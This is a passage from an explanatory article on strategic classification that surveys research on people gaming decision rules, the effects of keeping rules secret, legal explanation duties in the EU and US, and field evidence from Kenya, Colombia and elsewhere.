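- If she wrongly accepts someone, she discards all the rules that accept the features he showed, which are at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the total.
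- If she wrongly rejects someone, he had no acceptable option within reach, so he must have shown his original features. Each of his at most Δ + 1 options, counting those features, had fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the votes. At least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules therefore reject all of his options, and she discards those.

She never discards the perfect rule, so after *M* mistakes (1 − 1/(Δ + 2))^*M* · |*H*| is still at least 1, which means *M* is at most (Δ + 2) ln|*H*|. With ten alternatives and a thousand candidate rules, she makes at most 82 mistakes, compared with 9 for majority voting when nobody games. Some extra mistakes are unavoidable, because on some problems every method that doesn't randomize makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes.

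Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, show that an established method, the strategic perceptron, can make finitely many mistakes and still lead people to change their features infinitely often. They propose algorithms that look for the linear rule with the widest gap between the two groups' original features, and prove that under certain conditions both mistakes and manipulations eventually stop. The decision-maker must know the cost function to use these algorithms.

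### What randomizing the rule gains

The decision-maker can also choose her rule at random each time. Ahmadi and colleagues show that her regret may grow in proportion to the number of people if they know only the probabilities when they respond, but she can make it grow more slowly by revealing the chosen rule first.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives a simple method of this kind for *T* people and *n* candidate rules, one of them perfect. With a small probability *p* = √(ln *n*/*T*), the decision-maker accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change, so she sees the person's original features and can discard every candidate rule that would have misjudged him. The rest of the time, she picks one of the remaining rules at random. If most of them would judge the next person correctly, she probably will too. If many would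 be wrong, the next accept-everyone round removes them.

The decision-maker's expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to √(*T* ln *n*), a bound that does not depend on Δ. With a thousand rules (*n*) and ten thousand people (*T*), she would accept everyone about 2.6% of the time. Even that might be expensive for a lender, which would be giving loans to people it had good reason to refuse.

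Randomizing helps most when people have many alternatives and the decision-maker judges relatively few people. Hutton and colleagues prove that over a long enough period, randomizing can't beat the lower limit, roughly proportional to Δ, that applies to methods without randomness. If no candidate rule is perfect, randomizing still gives a regret proportional to √(*T* ln *n*), the same rate as in online learning without gaming. To achieve this rate in general, the decision-maker must sometimes use a rule outside her list, such as accepting everyone.

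These graph results all assume that the decision-maker knows who can change into what. Hutton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that without this knowledge, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules rather than to its logarithm. With a thousand rules, that could mean hundreds of mistakes instead of dozens.

### Rules with curved boundaries

Even a decision-maker who knows the costs may have trouble learning a rule more complicated than a straight cutoff. Filmus and colleagues built artificial rules that accept isolated points on a line and are easy to learn only if people cannot move. In their strongest version, a single class of rules becomes unlearnable if people can move any distance, however small.

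Their positive result relies on the fact that, after people respond, a rule accepts *x* if the original rule accepts some *x*′ within reach of *x*. If one formula describes what is within reach and another describes what the original rule accepts, the two combine into a formula for the new rule. On a line, a fixed formula of the permitted kind can produce only a limited number of separate accepted regions, whatever values its parameters take, while the artificial rules have no such limit. When some rule in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly like *k* ln(1/ε)/ε, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the rule. The general theorem leaves one constant unspecified, so a lender can't use it to work out how many records to collect, although Filmus and colleagues give explicit bounds for narrower classes.

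Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, show that responses can also make rules simpler. Suppose people can move up to a distance α in any direction. A straight boundary then just shifts by α, and the decision-maker can undo the effect by shifting it back. With a curved boundary, the accepted region expands by α on all sides. An accepted disk of radius *r* becomes one of radius *r* + α, while a rejected disk of radius *r* shrinks to *r* − α, or disappears if *r* is smaller than α. In terms of the curvature κ, which is 1/*r* for an accepted disk and −1/*r* for a rejected one, the new curvature is

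κ′ = κ/(1 + ακ).

κ′ therefore can never exceed 1/α, so sharp corners that point out of the accepted region become rounded. The decision-maker also can't accept only a small or narrow group, because everyone within α of any accepted point gets in. A neural network can normally approximate a boundary of almost any shape, but it can't overcome this limit, which comes from people's movement. With curved boundaries, knowing the cost exactly may therefore not be enough to restore the accuracy lost to gaming.

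The loss of detail sometimes makes learning easier. In the extreme case where everyone can reach every point, any rule that accepts anyone accepts everyone, so there is nothing left to learn. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that the complexity of a class can rise or fall, and that the fall can be arbitrarily large.

Curved boundaries also make it harder to calculate a best response, because usually no simple formula gives the nearest accepted point. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) compute the best response with a Lagrangian, which replaces the requirement to be accepted with a penalty for falling short. Their later paper, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, uses this calculation to train classifiers and reports better accuracy on common datasets after people respond.

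### When retraining settles down

Many institutions would skip all this and simply refit their rule to each new batch of data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, working with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, analyze this habit without assuming any particular cost function. Let *θ* be the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) the distribution of data that arises when the model is in use. If ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the model's loss on a case *Z*, its performative risk is

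PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The performatively optimal model minimizes PR(*θ*). A stable model *θ*ₛ instead minimizes E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] over all *θ* when *Z* is drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ), the data that *θ*ₛ produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Strategic classification is the special case in which *D*(*θ*) consists of people's best responses with their original labels. In this case, the Stackelberg leader's best rule is the performative optimum.

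They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which could also stand for a lender with two equally common types of borrower, *X* = 1 and *X* = −1. The lender predicts a default probability of ½ + *θX*. It charges more to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default, so the true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, where *ε* measures the effect of the prediction. If the lender refits by minimizing squared error, each new value of *θ* is *μ* plus *ε* times the old one. With *μ* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.25, retraining from *θ* = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches *μ*/(1 − *ε*), about 0.267.

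At that point the lender predicts a 76.7% default rate for the riskier type, and 76.7% of them do default. But the performative optimum is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or 0.4. There the lender predicts a 90% default rate for the riskier type, and 80% of them default. Its average squared error still falls from 0.179 to 0.170, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. The optimal model therefore pushes more of the riskier borrowers into default than the stable one does. Low performative risk is good for borrowers only if the loss function accounts for what happens to them.

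In general, retraining converges if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. *ε* is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and *β* limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If a small change in the model can make the data jump, retraining may never settle. For example, if an app forecasts that a road will be busy, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. The retrained app then forecasts an empty road, everyone drives there, and the forecasts keep alternating.

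Pass marks cause such jumps too, and even when retraining stops, it may stop at a bad rule. Suppose the school starts with a threshold of 50 and learns every year which families were qualified, including those it rejected. Families who started with 30 to 50 books all show up with exactly 50. Nearly all of them are unqualified, so the threshold that best fits the data is 51. The same thing happens the next year at 51, and the threshold rises again. Qualified families who started just below the new threshold also begin to buy books, and at about 60 they make up half of the families who show up with exactly the required number. Raising the threshold again would exclude as many qualified families as unqualified ones, so the school stops. It now wrongly admits the 10% of families who started with 40 to 50 books, although a threshold of 70 would make no mistakes.

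When people respond only weakly to a model, any stable model is close to any optimal one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a bound of 2*Lε*/*γ* on the distance between them, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can otherwise be far from optimal. *Performative Prediction* shows that an optimal model needn't be stable either, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the point. Miller and colleagues identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, meaning it has no misleading local minima, and give algorithms that minimize it directly. The school's problem doesn't meet those conditions. Raising the threshold anywhere between 50 and 70 would reduce its true error, but above 60 its yearly data no longer give it a reason to do so.

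## Does keeping the rule secret help?

The school had to raise its threshold from 50 books to 70 because families knew the rule. If they had known nothing, none would have bought a book. A threshold of 50 would have sorted everyone correctly, and the qualified families with 50 to 70 books would not have had to buy more. The school could even have asked whether a child enjoys reading, since nobody would have known which answer to give. In practice people usually have some idea of the rule, so the value of secrecy depends on what they do with partial knowledge.

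### The case for a vague rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best argument for secrecy. In its model, people have a prior, a probability for each rule the decision-maker might be using. They choose the change that maximizes their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

Suppose families think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 65 books. Within that range, each extra book raises the chance of admission by 1/25. Admission is worth 20 books to a family, so that increase is worth 20/25 of a book, which is less than the book costs, and buying is never worthwhile. The school can leave its threshold at 50 and judge everyone correctly, and nobody spends anything.

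This works only while families know little about the threshold. If they can narrow it to between 45 and 60 books, each extra book in that range raises their chance of admission by 1/15, and every family with between 40 and 60 books buys enough to reach 60. The school then wrongly admits the 10% of families who started with 40 to 50. When families think every threshold in a range is equally likely, and the range is narrower than 20 books, the school admits the same families as it would if it had published the top of the range as its threshold.

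Keeping a rule secret may be difficult. In Germany, for example, campaigners tried to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score by asking people to donate their records.

### The price of opacity

A cautious school might raise its threshold to 70 in case families find out, and keep it secret as well. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this combination and show that it can do much worse than publishing the rule. In their model, people see the features of some past applicants and the decisions on them, and use these to estimate the rule. Let *f* be the true rule, *f̂* the estimate and Δ_*f̂*(*x*) the features that a person shows when he responds to the estimate. The decision-maker's error rate is

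err(*f*, *f̂*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(Δ_*f̂*(*x*))].

The price of opacity is the extra error caused by keeping a rule secret instead of publishing it, err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*). If it is positive, the decision-maker would have made fewer errors by publishing the rule.

A small misjudgment of the threshold can lead to many wrong rejections. Suppose families believe that the threshold is 68. Those with 48 to 68 books buy up to 68, and those with 69 think they needn't buy anything. The school turns them all away. It wrongly rejects the 20% of families who started with 50 to 70 books, although the true rule and the estimate give different results for only 2% of families. If families believe instead that the threshold is 72, those with more than 52 books buy up to 72 and get in, so the error is only 2%.

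Under a given rule, secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. Someone who knows the rule will get in if he can afford to, and someone who misjudges it may miss his chance. Let *E* be the set of people who lose their acceptance in this way. Rejecting the qualified ones adds to the error, while rejecting the unqualified ones removes mistakes that the public rule would have made. Secrecy can't remove more mistakes than the public rule makes in total, which is err(*f*, *f*). The price is therefore at least Pr[*x* ∈ *E*] − 2 err(*f*, *f*), and it must be positive if

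Pr[*x* ∈ *E*] > 2 err(*f*, *f*).

When the public rule makes mistakes, secrecy can reduce them, which makes the price of opacity negative. If the school's threshold is 60 and everyone knows it, families with 40 to 50 books get in by mistake. If they think it is 70, they don't try to reach it, and the error disappears. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price of opacity in a simulated population of two overlapping bell-shaped groups, even when people could see many past decisions.

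In another simulation, people's features followed a bell curve centered on the true cutoff. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few decisions. After a hundred decisions, their estimates were almost perfect, but secrecy still raised the error rate by about 30 points. More information helped so little because an estimate slightly below the threshold does as much damage as one far below it.

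Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to each other. The rule used six features, including available credit, card use and length of credit history. A simple linear model was right 84% of the time when applicants didn't change their features in response, and Hardt and colleagues' algorithm did about as well when simulated applicants knew the rule. When each applicant had to estimate the rule from a few random decisions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than when they knew it. With 4,096 decisions, it was still about 4 points lower. Even with 1,024 decisions, many applicants changed their features in the right direction but stopped short of the boundary.

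In a version based on Prosper's social network, applicants saw only the results of their friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything. But nearly everyone whose result she saw had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused too.

The labels in this experiment came from Prosper's own credit grades rather than from repayments. The simulated applicants in the main tests trusted their estimates completely. A real applicant who wasn't sure of the threshold might aim a little above it, which would probably remove much of the error. The price of opacity compares secrecy with disclosure under one fixed rule, so it isn't evidence against a school setting its threshold at 50 and actually keeping families from learning it.

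### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also reveal partial information about the rule. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, she announces a list of possible rules that must include the real one. People drop any rule not on the list and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Employers do something similar when they tell candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees, and lenders do when they say they ignore collateral.

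In one of their examples, slightly rescaled here, one applicant has a score of 0 and another has 40, and only the second is qualified. Acceptance is worth 100 points of effort to each. The real threshold is 50, but both applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70.

| Announcement | Applicant with 0 | Applicant with 40 | Mistakes |
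|---|---|---|---|
| "The threshold is 50" | moves to 50, accepted | moves to 50, accepted | 1 |
| Nothing | moves to 70, accepted | moves to 70, accepted | 1 |
| "It is either 10 or 50" | moves to 10, rejected | moves to 50, accepted | 0 |

After the last announcement, both applicants think there is a two-thirds chance that the threshold is 10. The unqualified applicant would rather add 10 points for a two-thirds chance of passing than add 50 to be certain. The qualified one already has that two-thirds chance and needs only 10 more points to be certain. The announcement is true, but it works because it encourages the unqualified applicant to hope for a low threshold.

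Saying nothing can work in the same way. In another example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, only people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and acceptance is worth one point of effort. The best public threshold is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 will reach it, so the decision-maker is right only 55% of the time. Suppose the threshold is still 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Those who start between 0.9 and 1.8 move to 1.8 and fail, and only the qualified find it worthwhile to go on to 2. The decision-maker is then right about everyone, but 45% of the population has made an effort for nothing, which her payoff doesn't include.

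For rules with a single threshold, Cohen and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret never causes more false acceptances than full disclosure, whatever people believe about the rule, and that full disclosure never causes more false rejections than any other announcement. A lender who loses far more on a bad loan than she earns on a good one therefore has more reason to keep the rule secret. But if beliefs can take any form, finding the announcement that leads to the most accurate decisions is NP-hard.

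The decision-maker also has to know how people deal with uncertainty. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that people plan for the worst and change their features only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. In the last example, such people would all aim for 2, and the decision-maker would gain nothing by keeping the rule secret.

Publishing a list of quite different rules, without saying which one will be used, can still deter unqualified people who plan for the worst. Hikri and Rosenfeld imagine a firm that says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. A candidate who is good at both is already prepared, while a candidate who is good at only one would have to study the other and may decide against it. In a test on simulated data, a fully public linear rule reached 88.4% accuracy, a list of two rules 94.5%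 and a list of three 99.2%. The data suited the method, since three straight lines defined the true labels. A decision-maker who publishes the weight of each feature and hides only the threshold can't do better than the best linear rule would do without gaming, but one who publishes a list of different rules sometimes can.

Hikri and Rosenfeld also trained rules on US census data and simulated people's responses. When they designed a rule for full disclosure and then made it vague, accuracy quickly fell to 50%. When they chose the rule and the degree of vagueness together, accuracy rose as they allowed more vagueness, then leveled off. The cautious school that raises its threshold and then hides it is also making the mistake of hiding a rule designed for full disclosure.

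Vagueness can also waste the effort of people who take incomplete information at face value. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, consider people who want the highest score and see the scoring rule's weights with random errors added. If they believe what they see, their scores improve on average by as much as if they had seen the exact weights, but they put more effort into features that hardly count. With large enough errors, they would be better off doing nothing. People who can change their features easily then lose the most, because they make the largest changes. People who allow for the errors respond less when the information is less reliable, which limits their losses.

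### Hiding a rule that changes

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* considers a decision-maker who is still learning, so she changes her rule after mistakes, and who hides the current version. People respond to a weighted average of her earlier rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it.

In one of the paper's constructions, restated here in terms of trades and certificates, applicants in each of many trades can get certificate A or certificate B. The right rule accepts A in every trade except one, where it accepts B. If the rule is public, the decision-maker can start by accepting A everywhere. She learns which trade is the exception from her first mistake and switches to B there, and applicants follow at once. If the rule is hidden, qualified applicants in that trade keep getting A because it worked for so long,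 and she wrongly rejects them. If the history is long and every new applicant comes from that trade, this happens seven times when γ is 0.9 and 69 times when it is 0.99.

In the worst case, the delay multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ). She can avoid this increase by accepting anyone whom at least one surviving candidate rule would accept, but she may then make about as many mistakes as there are candidate rules.

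A decision maker who hides her rule also learns less from applicants. The voting method of Ahmadi and colleagues relies on wrongly rejected people showing their original features, but people who are guessing at the rule may have changed theirs. If *k* different kinds of applicant can end up with the same features, she may be unable to tell them apart, and in some problems this multiplies her mistakes by about *k*.

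These results cover methods that don't randomize, on problems where some candidate rule would make no mistakes. They also assume the worst possible order of applicants, so a real decision-maker might make far fewer mistakes. In the same model, a decision-maker who used the perfect rule from the start would make no mistakes even if she hid it, since the old rules people responded to would be the same as the current one. But keeping the same rule gives outsiders time to work it out. If she changes it to prevent this, qualified applicants may prepare for the wrong rule.

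### What the law requires

Lenders and other institutions often have to explain their decisions. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The duty mainly covers significant decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply when a loan officer really makes the decision.

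The EU's Court of Justice clarified this duty on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's in each case.

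Telling people how different data would have changed their result may help them game the rule more than showing them the formula would. An applicant who learns that one more credit account would have got him the loan knows what to do next time, even if he knows nothing about how the lender treats anyone else.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some uses, including credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so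 it may have little practical effect before those dates.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. The notice must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. Failing to reach the required score doesn't count as a specific reason. But the official commentary on the regulation lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. This is a kind of partial disclosure, though the lender has less choice about what to reveal than in the model of Cohen and colleagues.

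These laws don't generally require a lender to publish her whole formula, but they make it harder to keep applicants ignorant enough for secrecy to work. Secrecy is most likely to help when the decision-maker decides only once or a few times, loses more from false acceptances than from false rejections, and chooses a rule that suits what people actually believe. The organizers of a one-off grant competition might meet these conditions, but a lender who refuses thousands of people a year and must tell them why probably doesn't. She would be safer with a rule that still works when applicants know it.

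## Do real people respond as the model says?

To design a rule that still works once applicants know it, a decision-maker has to predict what they will do. Almost all the results so far come from theorems or from simulated people who follow a fixed formula. The few studies of real people suggest that they do respond to decision rules, but unevenly, often late, and with many mistakes.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

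The most thorough test took place in Kenya, where lenders offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that recorded the same kind of data, such as when people called or texted, and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants each week according to their phone use.

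In some weeks everyone got the same payment whatever they did, which showed the researchers how people normally behaved. In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen amount for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Participants generally did more of whatever the app paid for, but some behaviors changed far more than others. For each cent offered, people sent about 25 more texts a week, while the number of people they called during working hours rose by only about 0.5. Both averages are imprecise, though a joint test clearly rejects the idea that the payments had no effect.

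The researchers used these responses to estimate a cost for each behavior. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square, so someone who gets *β* cents per action will perform *β*/*c* more of them, where *c* measures how hard the behavior is to change. Their estimate of *c* is 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so one cent should produce about 29 more texts or two more calls. Receiving a call, which depends on somebody else, has a *c* of 1.11, and people could hardly change the average length of their calls.

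People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior, whereas the original model assumes that a given change is equally hard for everyone. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who called themselves good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so the researchers could not have identified the people best at gaming the rule by asking. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news story about an extreme case, in which a fraudster spent several months working out a digital lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

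Few lenders could run an experiment like this to learn their applicants' costs. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, rules built on the guesses still predicted one of two characteristics much better than ordinary rules did, and the other very slightly worse.

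### What participants did with the formula

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app classified them as a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. Some participants learned only which trait the app was predicting. Others saw the formula and could try different numbers on a calculator.

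People who didn't see the income formula made 4.7 fewer calls than usual and sent 12.5 more texts, both of which lowered their pay. Those who saw it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant individually, but the pattern held across all the rules in the experiment. About 75% of the estimated changes were in the profitable direction when people knew the formula, compared with 38.5% when they didn't.

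Publishing the ordinary rules raised their average error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64 per weekly payment. Björkegren and colleagues also tested rules that allowed for gaming. Their version for income cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 cents and ignored texts received, because texting habits are easy to change. When participants knew the rules that allowed for gaming, the average error was $4.13, 9.3% higher than when the ordinary rules were hidden. A decision-maker who had to publish her rule could have avoided more than half of the added error by allowing for gaming. This result pools several characteristics, and for income alone the difference between the two published rules could easily be due to chance.

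The researchers' model accurately predicted the robust rules' error once participants knew the rules ($4.02, against an actual $4.13). For the ordinary rules it predicted an error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. People exploited those rules much less than their estimated costs implied, possibly because the costs came from weeks when the app paid for a single behavior, while the rules combined up to three, often at a fraction of a cent each. In focus groups, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) found that people had trouble with decimals, so the app gave rates per ten texts or calls.

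Differences between people mattered a good deal. When the researchers left the unexplained part of those differences out of their model, it predicted the errors of published rules no better than a model that assumed nobody gamed them. A lender who knows only how hard it is for the average applicant to game a rule may therefore gain little from knowing this.

The experiment probably made gaming easier than it usually is. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, every participant took part in a discussion of how to change different behaviors. But participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and people might try harder for a mortgage. Payment also rose gradually with the score, whereas people in the standard model change their behavior to reach a pass mark.

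### Scores that pile up at a cutoff

From 1994, local governments in Colombia interviewed poorer households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance, so people wanted low scores. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people.

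Municipal officials received the formula for the score sometime after July 1997. From 1998, the records show far fewer people with scores just above 47 than just below, and the gap grew over the next five years. Ordinary household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, show no such gap. The standard model predicts this kind of pile-up when people learn a rule, but in the model they respond at once.

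However, much of the manipulation seems to have come from officials rather than families. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people in places where suspiciously many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. All of them scored 31 and had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, although they lived in different neighborhoods.

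Officials had a political reason to do this, since insurance could win votes. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. Before officials had the formula, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before elections. Camacho and Conover (2011) call that earlier behavior strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt. They also mention stories of families who cheated by hiding their belongings.

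A cost function for families would have predicted little of this. A family that had to hide its possessions one by one would stop at 47, but an official filling in a form can enter 31 just as easily and is deterred mainly by the risk of getting caught. The break seems to have been smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organizations, as one would expect if they made cheating riskier. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget.

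The same paper gives an example from Indonesia in which households themselves hid information. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people understated their ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

### Why there is often no jump

If everyone finds their exact best response, those for whom reaching the threshold is worth the effort move exactly to it, and nobody remains just below. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that if people who behave this way respond at all, they always produce a sudden jump in the distribution of features. The jump remains even if the effort needed to change features differs from person to person, or if people only come close to their best response.

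They argue that real data often show no jump. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so owners just below a rounding point have a reason to post fake reviews, but earlier research found no significant jump at those points. New York's high school exams did show jumps at the pass line until 2012, because teachers raised marks that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after a grading reform largely stopped this, although students still wanted to pass.

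The New York case is the most convincing, because it compares the same exams with and without the teachers' help. Like the officials in Colombia, the teachers knew the cutoff and could set the score directly. The credit score data are weaker evidence because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders used various cutoffs and information besides the score. The distribution would also look smooth if hardly anyone had tried to game their scores.

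The assumption of exact responses affects what the model predicts when institutions retrain their rules. In the earlier example, the school refitted its threshold every year and stopped at about 60 books. Suppose one family in ten never responds to the threshold. By the time it has risen to nearly 60, the school's records include some of these families who have between 50 and 60 books and are all qualified. The threshold that best fits the records is now 50. Once the school goes back to 50, other families start buying up to 50 again and the climb repeats, so the school never settles on a rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that desirable stable rules can disappear this way, however small the share of people who don't respond.

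In an alternative model called noisy response, each person finds the best response to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with the error drawn at random. People make these errors even when the rule is public. Because they aim at different points, the distribution stays smooth and stable rules exist again.

Allowing for people's errors also changes the best threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of families think the school's threshold is ten books lower than it is, a third know it, and a third think it is ten higher. If the school sets 70, the first group gets in only if they started with at least 70 books, the second if they started above 50, and the third if they started above 60. The school then wrongly rejects 10% of all families. With a threshold of 60, each of these starting points falls by ten, and the school misclassifies about 7% of families. No other threshold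 does better. A school that expected families to calculate perfectly would have chosen 70 and demanded more books from qualified families than it needed to. In simulations, Jagadeesan and colleagues similarly find that as the errors shrink, the best threshold approaches the extreme one in the standard model.

Models of noisy response still assume that people react at once. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models gradual adaptation, in which applicants and lenders slowly switch to whatever has worked better for others like them. Surprisingly, lenders who retrain faster can end up in a state where most unqualified applicants get approved by faking. The paper has no data on how fast real people adapt, so it can't show how likely this is.

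### Misjudging what counts

Random errors would roughly cancel out across many people, but some mistakes may go in the same direction. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this in an online study of 100 Americans. They asked each participant to advise a relative on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application. A bar chart showed the true weight an AI system gave to each part. Some participants saw two parts, a résumé and a cover letter, and others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile.

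An hour's work on one part added 5 points to its score for the first four hours, 2.5 points for the next four and 1 point after that. After four hours on one part, it was therefore worth continuing only if that part counted more than twice as much as the next best one. The participants' success depended heavily on the weights:

| Rule | Participants | Found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
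| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, most people spread their time too evenly. With two parts, the best answer was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but participants gave the résumé 2.1 hours too little on average. With four parts, they should have given the interview eight hours but gave it about four. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. A few people made the opposite mistake and put all ten hours into the most important part. When the weights were similar, those who went wrong put too much time into the résumé, which started with the lowest score.

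Ebrahimi and colleagues explain most of this with a formula from research on how people misjudge probabilities. Someone who sees a weight *z* on the most important part treats it as exp(−(−ln *z*)^*γ*), where *γ* = 1 means no error and lower values mean larger errors. They estimate that *γ* was at most 0.64 for participants with two parts of unequal weight. At that value, a person would treat weights of 70% and 30% as about 60% and 40%. The true weights differ by more than two to one, so the fifth hour should go to the heavier part. The perceived weights differ by less than that, so the hour would seem better spent on the lighter part.

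Other explanations are possible. The best answer required some arithmetic, which people might get wrong even if they read the chart correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike leaving any part untouched. The relative was also imaginary and participants earned an hourly rate, so they had less reason to take care than a real applicant would.

As with a secret rule, such mistakes help the decision-maker when they keep out unqualified people and hurt her when they keep out qualified ones. Suppose 100 applicants would all reach a lender's threshold if they read the weights correctly, but half misjudge the weights and fall short. If 30 of the 100 are creditworthy, the lender avoids about 35 bad loans and loses about 15 good ones. If 70 are creditworthy, those numbers are reversed. In a simulated example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the decision-maker knows about the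 mistakes and chooses the best rule for them, but still does worse than if people made none.

### When good writing stops being costly

Language models can reduce the effort gaming takes for everyone at once. A cover letter written for a particular job used to take time, so an employer could read it as a sign of interest and ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job before language models became available, but not afterwards.

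Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In their simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The actual effect so far may be smaller, because written applications may still reveal something about ability.

Tailored letters could always be faked, but they were informative because able workers could write one with less effort or had more to gain from it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* makes a similar point about phone data, where gaming can even improve predictions if it is easier for the people the decision-maker wants to select than for everyone else. A language model that writes a good letter for anyone removes this difference. A decision-maker who has carefully measured how hard it is to change each feature may therefore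 have to measure again when a new tool appears, even if she is judging the same people.

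## Can people be led to improve instead of gaming?

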